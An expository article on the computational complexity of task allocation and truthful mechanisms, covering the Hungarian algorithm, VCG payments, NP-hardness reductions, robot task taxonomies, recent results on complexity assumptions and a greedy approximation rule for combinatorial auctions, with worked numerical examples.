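# The computational hardness of efficient task allocation, and what it leaves truthful mechanisms able to achieve

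## Tasks, agents and the meaning of an efficient assignment

Task allocation is the problem of dividing tasks among agents so that the result is as good as possible by some agreed measure. The agents may be workers, firms bidding for contracts, machines in a factory or computers on a network. The usual measures are the total cost of the work, the total value the agents get from what they receive, and the time at which the last agent finishes.

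Finding a good allocation is hard for two reasons. First, the number of ways to divide the tasks grows so quickly that no computer can check them all, and for many versions of the problem nobody has found a fast method that avoids the search. Second, the agents tend to know their own costs while whoever assigns the tasks does not, and an agent may gain by misstating them. Nisan and Ronen's *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001) gave its name to the field that studies both problems together.

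The theory of task allocation draws on economics and computer science, which use the word "efficient" differently. Economists call an allocation efficient if it has the highest total value, while computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it stays fast on large inputs. Much of the theory concerns cases where no known algorithm finds the highest-value allocation quickly when the input is large.

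### The model

The standard model has n agents and m tasks (much of the scheduling literature swaps the letters). An allocation gives each agent a set of tasks, possibly empty, and gives no task to more than one agent. Each agent has a cost for every set of tasks. In the simplest case, the cost of a set is the sum of the costs of its tasks, so a table with one number per agent and task describes all the costs. In other cases, the cost of a task depends on what else the agent does. Two deliveries to the same street cost a driver little more than one, while a second long shift on the same day may cost a worker far more than the first.

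A closely related model replaces the tasks with items that the agents want, such as broadcasting licences or hours on a computer. Each agent has a valuation, a function that gives its value for every set of items. The social welfare of an allocation is the sum of all agents' values, net of cost, for the sets they receive. The sum excludes payments because whatever one party pays, another receives.

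Formally, a task that costs an agent 5 is an item worth −5 to it. Nisan and Ronen use this convention, defining an agent's valuation as the negative of the total time it spends on its tasks. Maximising social welfare then means minimising total cost.

Treating tasks as items in an auction works less well when nobody wants the tasks. Many auction theorems assume that an extra item never makes an agent worse off, because the agent can throw it away, but an agent that receives an unwanted task still has to do it. A seller can also keep some items, whereas most task problems require every task to be done.

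### Fast algorithms, hard problems and approximation

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. There are 10^50 ways to assign 50 tasks to 10 agents. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^24 years to check them all. An algorithm whose steps grow as the cube of the number of tasks would need about 125,000 steps.

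Complexity theory classifies problems by phrasing them as yes-or-no questions, so "Which allocation is cheapest?" becomes "Is there an allocation that costs at most 100?" The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. The class NP, which includes all of P, contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. When the costs are given in a table, the allocation question belongs to NP because the allocation itself is the proof, and an algorithm can check it by adding up the costs and comparing the sum with 100.

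A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier noted in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs about a related question, VP versus VNP, according to Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), but P versus NP remained open. Hardness results about allocation therefore carry the condition "unless P = NP".

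When the exact optimum is too hard to compute, the next best thing is a fast algorithm with a guarantee. Its approximation ratio is the worst-case factor, over all inputs, by which its solution falls short of the optimum. If an algorithm never produces an allocation that costs more than twice the minimum, its ratio is at most 2. When the goal is to maximise value, a ratio of 2 means that the algorithm always achieves at least half the maximum. A ratio of 1 means that the solution is always optimal. Some authors, including Procaccia, Tan and de Raaij (2026) in *Strategyproof Approximation Algorithms*, invert the ratio for maximisation problems, so a ratio of 2 becomes one half.

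### One table, two problems

Three agents face three tasks. The entries are hours, and an hour of work costs any agent one unit of money.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose first that costs add up and an agent may take any number of tasks. Each task can then be assigned separately to the agent with the lowest cost for it. Agent 1 has the lowest number in every column and gets all three tasks, at a total cost of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. This takes n × m steps, one for each entry, and doesn't require searching through the 27 possible allocations.

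The same table shows why approximation ratios do not carry over between costs and values. The most expensive allocation costs 4 + 6 + 8 = 18, twice the minimum. If each finished task is worth 10 to the person who commissions it, the best allocation yields a net value of 30 − 9 = 21 and the worst yields 30 − 18 = 12, a ratio of 1.75. If each task is worth 100, the figures are 291 and 282, and the worst allocation comes within about 3% of the best. The cheapest allocation is the best in every version, but whether another allocation counts as nearly optimal depends on whether we measure cost or net value, and on how much each task is worth.

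Suppose next that each agent must take exactly one task. This is the assignment problem. The columns are no longer independent, because agent 1 is the fastest at all three tasks but can take only one. Choosing the available agent-task pair with the shortest time at each step gives task A to agent 1 for 2 hours, which leaves B for agent 2 and C for agent 3 at 5 hours each, a total of 12 hours. The optimum is 11 hours, with agent 1 doing B, agent 2 doing A and agent 3 doing C.

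With three agents there are only six assignments to compare. With 20 there are about 2.4 × 10^18. The Hungarian algorithm avoids the comparison. It rests on the fact that a one-task-each assignment uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers the cost of every assignment by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Subtract 2, 3 and 4 from the three columns, then 1 from the second row and 1 from the third:

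| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The subtracted numbers add up to 11. No entry in the reduced table is negative, so no assignment can cost less than 11 in the original table. The complete assignment 1B, 2A and 3C uses only zeros, so it costs exactly 11 and is optimal. The subtracted numbers are a certificate of optimality, because anyone can use them to verify the optimum without repeating the search.

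In larger tables the first subtractions rarely leave enough zeros in the right places, so the algorithm alternates between two moves. It looks for a chain of transfers, in which one agent moves to another task where it has a zero, a second agent takes over the vacated task, and so on, until one more agent has a task. If there is no such chain, it changes the row and column numbers so that a new zero can appear, while keeping every entry non-negative and raising the total subtracted. *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (Kuhn, 1955) describes this method for scores to be maximised. There the row and column numbers form a "budget" whose total is at least the score of any assignment, and the two are equal at the optimum.

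With whole-number scores, each adjustment of the budget lowers its total by at least one, so the procedure must stop. James Munkres observed in 1957 that it stops in polynomial time, and Bertsekas (1981) gives a running time of order n³ for a full table of integers. Kuhn named the method after the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, whose ideas he had combined. He later recounted that an essentially identical algorithm had turned up in 2005 in the posthumous papers of Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851.

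### Lowest cost and earliest finish

In the version where an agent may take several tasks, the cheapest allocation has agent 1 working for nine hours while the other two do nothing. The makespan, the time at which the most heavily loaded agent finishes, is therefore nine hours. If the tasks are parts of one project, this is how long the project takes.

Moving task C to agent 3 raises the total cost from 9 to 10 and cuts the makespan from 9 to 5. No allocation finishes sooner, because only agent 1 can do B or C in under 5 hours, and it needs 7 hours to do both.

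The allocation with the smallest total workload can have a makespan almost n times the optimum, where n is the number of agents. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with n agents and n tasks in which agent 1 needs slightly less than one hour for each task and every other agent needs exactly one hour. Minimizing total workload gives agent 1 all the tasks and almost n hours of work, although assigning one task to each agent would finish the job in one hour. The ratio cannot exceed n. The makespan of the minimum-workload allocation is at most its total workload, and every other allocation has at least as large a total to divide among n agents, so some agent must work for at least 1/n of that minimum total.

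The two objectives also differ in difficulty. With additive costs, giving each task to the agent with the lowest cost for it minimizes the total, while finding the minimum makespan is NP-hard.

### Private costs and payments

So far the table has been public. Suppose instead that only the agent itself knows its row. A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an allocation and payments. An agent's utility is the payment it receives minus the cost of its work. A mechanism is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting.

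Simple payment rules fail this test. With no payment, agent 1 would report enormous costs to avoid being given any work. If the mechanism pays each agent its reported cost, agent 1 can report 2.9 hours for task A instead of 2, keep the task because agent 2 reports 3, and receive 0.9 more than its true cost.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism solves the problem in great generality. It chooses the allocation with the highest social welfare according to the agents' reports, and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. *The VCG Mechanism* (Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij, 2026) defines agent i's payment as M − W(x), where x is the chosen allocation, W(x) is the welfare of the other agents under x, and M is the highest welfare they could reach if i were absent.

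Truthfulness follows from agent i's utility, which is its own value from x, plus W(x), minus M. The first two terms add up to the social welfare of x, and M does not depend on anything i reports. Agent i therefore does best when the mechanism picks the allocation with the highest social welfare according to i's true costs and the others' reports, and an honest report makes the mechanism do that. An agent also does not lose by taking part, provided that the mechanism could always have left it idle.

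With tasks, an agent's presence usually saves the others work, so M − W(x) is negative and the agent receives money. Here "if i were absent" must mean that i does none of the work. In the textbook formula for items, known as the Clarke pivot rule, M is the best outcome for the others among all allocations, including those in which i does the work. For the table, that outcome is agent 1 doing everything, so agent 1 would receive nothing for nine hours of labour. Nisan points out in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that the rule does not fit costs as it stands, and that M should be the best the others could do without i.

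Without agent 1, the three tasks would take at least 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 hours of work in total. With agent 1, the other agents do no work. Agent 1 therefore receives 13 for nine hours of work and gains 4. Removing agent 2 or agent 3 would not change the assignment, so they receive nothing. Agent 1 would also receive 13 if each task were auctioned separately to the lowest bidder at the second-lowest bid, a rule that Nisan and Ronen call MinWork. Overstating no longer helps agent 1. If it reports 4 hours for task A, it saves 2 hours of work but loses a payment of 3.

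In the one-task-each version, two agents cannot cover three tasks, so "without agent i" has no meaning. The same problem arises for Nisan in buying a route through a network whose links have different owners, and he assumes that a route still exists if any one link is removed. Here, an outside contractor who will do any task for a publicly known fee of 10 can take the task left over.

| | Task | Own cost | Lowest total without this agent | Cost to the others with it | Payment received |
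|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | B | 3 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | A | 3 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Agent 3 | C | 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |

Agent 2 receives 9 rather than the contractor's fee of 10 because, without it, agent 1 could switch from B to A and save an hour. VCG guarantees the lowest total cost but does not limit the total payment, which here is 29 for work that costs 11.

These calculations require an exact optimum for the allocation and another for each agent removed in turn. For the table, that means at most four runs of a fast algorithm. In many other settings, such as when the value of a task depends on which others come with it, finding even one exact optimum is NP-hard. An approximation algorithm would supply an allocation in reasonable time, but the proof of truthfulness relies on x being the best allocation available, and Nisan and Ronen warn that substituting a non-optimal algorithm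 usually destroys truthfulness. The welfare lost to limited computing time, and the further welfare lost to keeping reports honest, depend on the form of the agents' costs and values.

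## Which features make efficient assignment NP-hard

Writers on multi-agent systems often describe task allocation as NP-hard without saying which version they mean. In *COALESCE*, Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) call assigning tasks to agents "a fundamental problem, often NP-hard in the general case". Their framework lets an agent built on a large language model outsource parts of its work to other such agents. For each subtask, the agent compares its own cost with a contractor's price, allowing for delay, data transfer and risk. If the total cost is the sum of the subtask costs and every contractor can take on all the work, the problem is easy, because each subtask can go to the cheapest agent. Whether a more complex version is NP-hard depends on which features it adds.

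### Restrictions that keep the problem easy

The problem can still be solved in polynomial time under many realistic restrictions. If an agent lacks the licence for a task, a prohibitive cost for that pair rules it out. If an agent may take up to three tasks, replacing its row in the cost table with three copies restores one-task-each assignment, with zero-cost dummy tasks for the copies that stay idle. In both cases, the total cost is still a sum of one number per assigned agent-task pair, and the restrictions only limit how many tasks each agent takes.

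Efficient assignment can be NP-hard when a task's value to an agent depends on the agent's other tasks, or when a limit applies to the tasks' combined size instead of their number.

### A cap on value

Suppose each task has a weight, and an agent values a set of tasks at their total weight, up to a fixed cap. A contractor whose client pays for at most 40 hours a week values tasks this way. Finding the allocation with the highest social welfare is NP-hard even with two such agents.

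The proof starts from the PARTITION problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. Given a list of positive whole numbers with an even total, PARTITION asks whether one can split the list into two groups with equal sums. Call the total 2B. Create one task for each number, with that number as its weight, and two agents that both value a set S at

v(S) = min(B, total weight of S).

This conversion, called a reduction, needs only a few additions and a halving. Neither agent's value can exceed B, so social welfare cannot exceed 2B. Welfare reaches 2B only if each agent receives tasks of total weight at least B. Together the two sets of tasks weigh at most 2B, so each must weigh exactly B, and they therefore solve PARTITION. Conversely, any solution to PARTITION gives an allocation with welfare 2B.

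Take the weights 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so that B = 5.

| Agent 1's tasks | Agent 2's tasks | Total weights | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 6 and 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 7 and 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

Of the 64 ways to hand out all six tasks, 10 reach the maximum welfare. The weights 3, 3, 3 and 1 also add up to 10, but no group of them adds up to 5, and the best possible welfare is 9. An algorithm that finds the maximum welfare therefore also solves PARTITION, because an even split exists exactly when the maximum is 2B. This makes the welfare problem NP-hard too. Without the cap, every allocation that hands out all the tasks would be worth 10, so any of them would be optimal.

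This hardness depends on large numbers. A simple method for PARTITION lists every sum that some group of the weights can reach, starting with 0. After the weight 3 the list holds 0 and 3, and after the first 2 it holds 0, 2, 3 and 5, which settles the question. The method can ignore sums above B, so it takes roughly m × B steps for m weights. That is fast when the weights have a few digits, but impractical when there are many weights of 50 digits each. Complexity theorists call such problems weakly NP-hard.

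With many agents the problem becomes strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. Suppose n agents with cap B face 3n tasks of total weight nB, each weighing more than B/4 and less than B/2. The agents obtain all the value only if each gets exactly three tasks with total weight B. Garey and Johnson proved in 1975 that deciding whether such a division exists is strongly NP-hard.

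### Bundles, teams and time

If each agent wants one particular set of tasks and nothing less, choosing which agents to satisfy is the set packing problem. It can be solved in polynomial time when no set has more than two tasks, but it is NP-hard when sets may have three. Tasks that need several agents cause the same difficulty. Assigning a two-person job means choosing a group of three, the job and both workers, and finding the best teams is NP-hard if the value depends on who works with whom.

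A schedule over time, by contrast, does not make the problem hard by itself. Suppose the aim is to minimise the sum of the tasks' finishing times. In the three-agent table, agent 1 needs 2, 3 and 4 hours for tasks A, B and C. If it does them in that order, they finish at hours 2, 5 and 9, a total of 16. This equals 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4, because the hours for A are part of all three finishing times, those for B are part of two, and those for C are part of one. The hours for the last task on an agent's list thus count once, those for the second-last twice, and so on. The Hungarian algorithm can therefore find the best schedule from a table with one row for each place on each agent's list, where the agent's hours are multiplied by the number for that place.

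This method fails when some tasks matter more than others and their finishing times are weighted accordingly. The effect of scheduling a task early then depends on which tasks follow it, not only on how many. Bruno, Coffman and Sethi showed in 1974 that this version is NP-hard even with two identical agents. Minimising the makespan is also NP-hard, by another reduction from PARTITION.

### A classification from robotics

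Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A Formal Analysis and Taxonomy of Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, sort allocation problems by three distinctions. Each robot does a single task at a time (ST) or several (MT). Each task needs a single robot (SR) or several (MR). The planner either makes an instantaneous assignment (IA) or plans a sequence of tasks for each robot, called time-extended assignment (TA).

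| Class | Corresponding problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ST-SR-IA | Assignment problem | Polynomial |
| ST-SR-TA | Scheduling on unrelated machines with weighted finishing times | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-IA | Set partitioning: dividing the robots into teams | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-TA | Scheduling tasks that occupy several machines at once | Strongly NP-hard |
| MT-SR-IA | Set partitioning, with robots and tasks exchanged | Strongly NP-hard |
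| MT-MR-IA | Set covering: choosing teams that may overlap | Strongly NP-hard |

The two classes missing from the table, in which multi-task robots plan over time, are NP-hard as well.

Only one class is easy, but each class is labeled by its hardest problem, so a hard class can contain easy problems. ST-SR-TA contains the unweighted problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves. MT-SR-IA contains the case where a robot can do any number of tasks at once and the tasks don't affect one another, so each task goes to the robot that is best at it. To tell whether a problem is hard, one therefore needs to know how the value of one assignment depends on the others, as well as whether robots multitask or plan ahead.

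Gerkey and Matarić left most such dependencies out of their scheme. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) added them. In one of its categories, a robot's utility for a task depends on the other tasks in its schedule, as when it has to travel between sites. Even with only one robot, and so nothing to allocate, finding the shortest route through the sites is then the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

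### Agents in a network

In *Distributed Task Allocation in Social Networks*, De Weerdt, Zhang and Klos (2007) study agents that can ask only their neighbours in a network for help. Each task arrives at one agent and needs resources that may have to come from several. De Weerdt et al. prove that it is NP-hard to find the best allocation, or even to approximate it within a certain factor.

The problem is NP-hard because a task can need several resources at once, not because the network limits which agents can take it. It remains NP-hard even when every agent is a neighbour of every other and the network restricts nothing. If every task needed only one agent, a rule that tasks may go only to neighbours would just delete cells from the cost table, and the problem would stay easy. A sparse network can even make the problem easier, because if it splits into small separate groups, an algorithm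 can solve each group on its own.

### Fair contracts

Fairness can make assignment hard even when each agent gets only one task. *Welfare in Envy-free Contracts* (Chen, Chen and Yamashita, 2026) models an employer who gives each agent at most one task and cannot see whether the agent makes an effort. The employer therefore pays the agent a share of the task's reward, and only if the task succeeds. Agents differ in their costs and chances of success. An agent with no task envies another if it would gain from doing that agent's task for the same share, and the employer must leave no agent envious.

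Suppose a single task has a reward of 10. Agent 1 always succeeds, at a cost of 6, so its welfare is 10 − 6 = 4. Agent 2 succeeds half the time, at a cost of 2, so its welfare is 5 − 2 = 3. Without fairness, the employer picks agent 1 and must offer it at least 60% of the reward. Agent 2 would envy agent 1, because at that share it could expect 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1. The employer can avoid this by giving the task to agent 2 for 40% of the reward, which wouldn't cover agent 1's cost, but welfare then falls from 4 to 3.

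If there were more tasks, the employer could instead end agent 2's envy by assigning it another one, but the pay for that task might make a third agent envious. How hard such chains of envy are to resolve depends on how many tasks each agent could profit from. When no agent could profit from more than two, an envious agent without a task has only one alternative, so each step determines the next. Chen and colleagues use this to find the best fair allocation in polynomial time.

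The problem is NP-hard when each agent has three interesting tasks. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". An agent that represents a variable chooses between two tasks, one for true and one for false. Each condition has a further task, which an agent can take without creating envy only if that agent's alternative holds.

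Without the fairness requirement, an ordinary matching algorithm solves the same problem for any number of interests. Chen and colleagues also show that the fair version can be solved in polynomial time if all success probabilities and rewards are equal. The hardness comes from combining fairness with differences among agents and among tasks. If agents may take several tasks, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any constant approximation ratio unless P = NP.

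### Agents that compete for one machine

"Multi-agent scheduling" can also refer to problems in which the agents own the jobs rather than perform them. The jobs must share a machine, and each agent cares only about its own. Agnetis, Mirchandani, Pacciarelli and Pacifici (2004) analysed the two-agent case in *Scheduling Problems with Two Competing Agents*.

Suppose agent A wants a low sum of finishing times, while agent B only needs its jobs done by their deadlines. A fast algorithm builds the schedule from the end. If one of B's jobs can finish last without missing its deadline, it goes last; otherwise A's longest job does. The algorithm then repeats this step for the remaining jobs. For example, suppose A has jobs of 1 and 4 hours, and B has a 3-hour job due by hour 5. The work takes 8 hours in total, so B's job would miss its deadline if it went last, and A's 4-hour job goes there instead.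 B's job can then finish at hour 4, so it goes second, and A's 1-hour job goes first. A's jobs finish at hours 1 and 8, for a total of 9, compared with 12 if B's job had gone first.

Suppose agents A and B share one machine, and each cares about the sum of its own jobs' finishing times. Minimising A's sum while keeping B's below a given limit is NP-hard, although running the shortest jobs first would be optimal for either agent alone. The difficulty comes from the second objective, since with only one machine there is no assignment to decide.

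### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as inputs grow, so it does not rule out solving small problems exactly. There are about a million ways to allocate 20 tasks between two agents, and a computer can check them all in well under a second.

NP-hardness also does not describe typical inputs. Borgs, Chayes and Pittel (2001) studied PARTITION for m random numbers of b binary digits each. When m is well above b and the total is even, there are almost always an enormous number of ways to split the numbers into two sets with equal sums, but when m is well below b, there is almost never one. The hard cases that the theorem guarantees may be rare or common in a given application, and we can tell which only from that application's data.

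Some NP-hard problems can be approximated very well, so NP-hardness alone does not show how hard a problem is to approximate. For the two agents with capped values, a simple rule is to give each task in turn to the agent with the lighter load. The difference between the loads then never exceeds the largest weight, so the welfare lost is at most half that weight. If no task makes up more than 1% of the total weight, the rule achieves at least 99.5% of the maximum welfare. Finding fair contracts with several tasks per agent is also NP-hard, but no such guarantee is possible there unless P = NP.

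### The assumptions in December 2026

All these hardness results depend on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Some sharper results used to need further assumptions, and the standing of two of those assumptions changed in October 2026.

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns constraints on pairs of variables in which each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. If all the constraints can hold together, suitable values are easy to find by choosing a value for one variable and following the constraints from there. But when some must fail, Khot conjectured, it is NP-hard to tell whether almost all the constraints can hold or almost none can, given enough possible values per variable. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to achieve an approximation even slightly better than the one from semidefinite programming,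 a standard technique, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in a release it announced on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The proof has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a proof, bounds derived from the conjecture no longer need to assume it. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*, point out that their bound would then need only P ≠ NP, though they still list the conjecture as an assumption.

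The Unique Games Conjecture implies stronger hardness bounds for ordering tasks in scheduling. Suppose a planner wants to satisfy as many requests of the form "a before b" as possible, but cannot meet them all. For any order, either it or its reverse satisfies at least half the requests, which gives an approximation ratio of 2. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra showed in *Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard* (2008) that, if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant ratio below 2. Without the conjecture, Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner (2013) proved NP-hardness only for constant ratios below 15/14.

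Some scheduling bounds do not gain in this way. Bansal and Khot (2009) derived a factor-2 bound for weighted finishing times on one machine, where some tasks must precede others, from a stronger version of the conjecture, so a proof of the original version does not by itself settle that case. The classic bounds for makespan do not depend on the conjecture.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with N variables needs at least 2^(cN) steps in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published another refutation soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(N log log N / √log N), times a polynomial factor. That exponent grows more slowly than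 N. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis, as Szeider confirms in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler proof.

The refutation removes the support for many claims about exactly how slow an algorithm must be, though those claims may still be true. It does not affect NP-hardness or any approximation bound that assumes only P ≠ NP.

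The list-of-sums method for PARTITION also solves Subset Sum, the more general problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target T. Its running time is roughly proportional to T. Abboud, Bringmann, Hermelin and Shabtay showed in 2019 that no algorithm can substantially improve on this if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That hypothesis is stronger than ETH and fails if ETH does, so their argument no longer supports the bound.

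The other result concerns the makespan on identical machines. Chen, Jansen and Zhang (2014) showed that, under ETH, getting within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum takes time almost exponential in 1/ε. They ruled out a running time of 2^O((1/ε)^(1−δ)) plus a polynomial for any δ > 0. Bounds of this form can still hold under a weaker assumption. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis. For 3-SAT, it states that no algorithm reduces the exponent of the running time to N^(1−δ) for any fixed δ > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis because they divide N by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of N.

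Brunner and colleagues show that most reductions from 3-SAT still give a lower bound under this hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For instance, where ETH ruled out a running time of 2^o(√N), the older hypothesis rules out 2^(N^0.49). Chen, Jansen and Zhang's bound already allows for such a loss, so it should hold unchanged. The Subset Sum bound concerns a constant factor in the exponent, and the older hypothesis is too coarse to establish it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers some other bounds from a different assumption that is standard in the study of problems with a small parameter.

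None of this speeds up the allocation of real tasks. For formulas with a bounded number of conditions per variable, Dias and Lima (2026) calculate in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that the running time guaranteed by OpenAI's proof beats trying every possibility only once the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm does not help with Subset Sum either, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

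A separate result in OpenAI's release of 6 October improves the worst case for Subset Sum. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives a running time of O(2^(0.49m)) for m numbers, compared with about 2^(0.5m) for earlier methods. Ignoring constant factors, this halves the work for 100 numbers. The same collection includes a polynomial-time algorithm for scheduling on three identical machines. Minimising the makespan for tasks of arbitrary length is NP-hard even on two machines, so that algorithm cannot do it unless P = NP.

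## Tasks that are worth doing only together

A haulage firm may find a load from Lyon to Milan worth carrying only if it also gets a load for the return trip. Economists call tasks complements when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In *Improved Algorithms for Optimal Winner Determination in Combinatorial Auctions and Generalizations*, Sandholm and Suri (2000) propose allocating complementary tasks efficiently through combinatorial auctions, in which agents bid on whole sets of tasks.

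In the simplest case, an agent wants one particular bundle of tasks and assigns zero value to any set that doesn't contain the whole bundle. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham call such an agent single-minded in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. They cite a report that bidders for timber-harvesting rights in New Zealand were nearly single-minded, since each typically wanted all the locations in one area.

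### Choosing the winners

Each single-minded agent i reports a bundle S_i and a value v_i. The winner determination problem is to choose agents whose bundles do not overlap, so that the sum of their values is as high as possible. This is the weighted set packing problem, as Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm note in *The Winner Determination Problem*.

The problem is easy for some patterns of bundles. If the tasks lie in a row, like the sections of a road, and every agent wants a consecutive stretch, an algorithm can solve it by working along the row and recording the best total up to each point. In general, though, the problem is NP-hard and very hard to approximate.

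The proof starts from the independent set problem. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edges between them, and the problem is to find the largest one. The proof turns a graph into an allocation problem by making every vertex an agent and every edge a task. Each agent wants all the edges that meet its vertex, and values the full set at 1. Two agents compete for a task exactly when an edge joins their vertices, so the possible groups of winners are the independent sets, and the social welfare is the number of winners.

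For example, take four vertices with edges 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 2–3. Agent 1 wants the first three edges, agent 2 wants 1–2 and 2–3, agent 3 wants 1–3 and 2–3, and agent 4 wants only 1–4. If agent 1 wins, nobody else can. The best welfare is 2, when agent 4 and either agent 2 or agent 3 win.

Johan Håstad proved in 1999 that, unless NP = ZPP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the largest independent set in a graph with N vertices within a factor N^(1−ε), for any ε > 0. He stated the result for cliques, groups of vertices in which every pair shares an edge, but swapping joined and unjoined pairs turns one problem into the other. ZPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm solves without error in polynomial time on average. Håstad needed to assume NP ≠ ZPP because his reduction makes random choices. Under P ≠ NP alone, his method gave only N^(1/2−ε). Zuckerman (2007), in *Linear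 Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number*, replaced the random choices with an explicit construction, so the N^(1−ε) result now requires only P ≠ NP.

A graph with N vertices has fewer than N² edges, so the number of tasks m is less than N². An algorithm for winner determination with ratio m^(1/2−ε) would approximate independent set within (N²)^(1/2−ε) = N^(1−2ε), which is impossible unless P = NP. Håstad's weaker factor would rule out only ratios below about m^(1/4).

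The result is worse when measured by the number of agents, n. Giving the most valuable agent its bundle and ignoring everyone else achieves a ratio of n, and no polynomial-time algorithm achieves n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0 unless P = NP.

The obstacle here is computation, not communication. A single-minded agent can describe its whole valuation with one set and one number. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025) point out in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* that the agents could therefore report everything if computing time were unlimited.

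### A greedy rule that nearly matches the limit

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham found a simple rule whose ratio is √m. It ranks the bids by

r_i = v_i / √s_i,

where s_i is the number of tasks in agent i's bundle. It then goes down the list and accepts every bid whose bundle does not overlap with one it has already accepted. Apart from sorting the bids, this takes one pass through the list.

To prove the ratio, let G be the group of winners under the greedy rule and O an optimal group, with total values ALG and OPT respectively.

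1. Every agent j in O has a "blocker" i in G, whose bundle shares a task with j's and whose score r_i is at least r_j. If j itself wins under the greedy rule, it counts as its own blocker. The bundles in O do not overlap, so agent i can block at most s_i of them, one for each of its tasks. Adding up the squared scores gives Σ_O r_j² ≤ Σ_G s_i r_i².
2. By the definition of the score, s_i r_i² = v_i². For non-negative numbers, the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum. Therefore Σ_G s_i r_i² = Σ_G v_i² ≤ ALG².
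3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ a_j b_j)² ≤ (Σ a_j²)(Σ b_j²). With a_j = r_j and b_j = √s_j, it gives OPT² = (Σ_O r_j √s_j)² ≤ (Σ_O r_j²)(Σ_O s_j).
4. The bundles in O do not overlap, so together they contain at most m tasks, and Σ_O s_j ≤ m.

Combining the four lines gives OPT² ≤ m × ALG², and so OPT ≤ √m × ALG.

An instance with nine tasks comes close to this worst case:

| | Bundle | Value | Score |
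|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 | All nine tasks | 10 | 10/√9 ≈ 3.33 |
| Agents 1 to 9 | One task each, all different | 3.3 each | 3.3/√1 = 3.3 |

The greedy rule accepts agent 0, which leaves nothing for the others, and gets 10. The optimum serves the other nine agents for 9 × 3.3 = 29.7. The ratio is 2.97, just under √9 = 3.

With these numbers, the missing 0.03 comes from line 1 of the proof, where the left side is 9 × 3.3² = 98.01 and the right side is 9 × (10/3)² = 100. The other three lines hold with equality. As the nine small bids rise towards 10/3, the gap closes and the ratio approaches 3. The same construction with m tasks brings the ratio arbitrarily close to √m.

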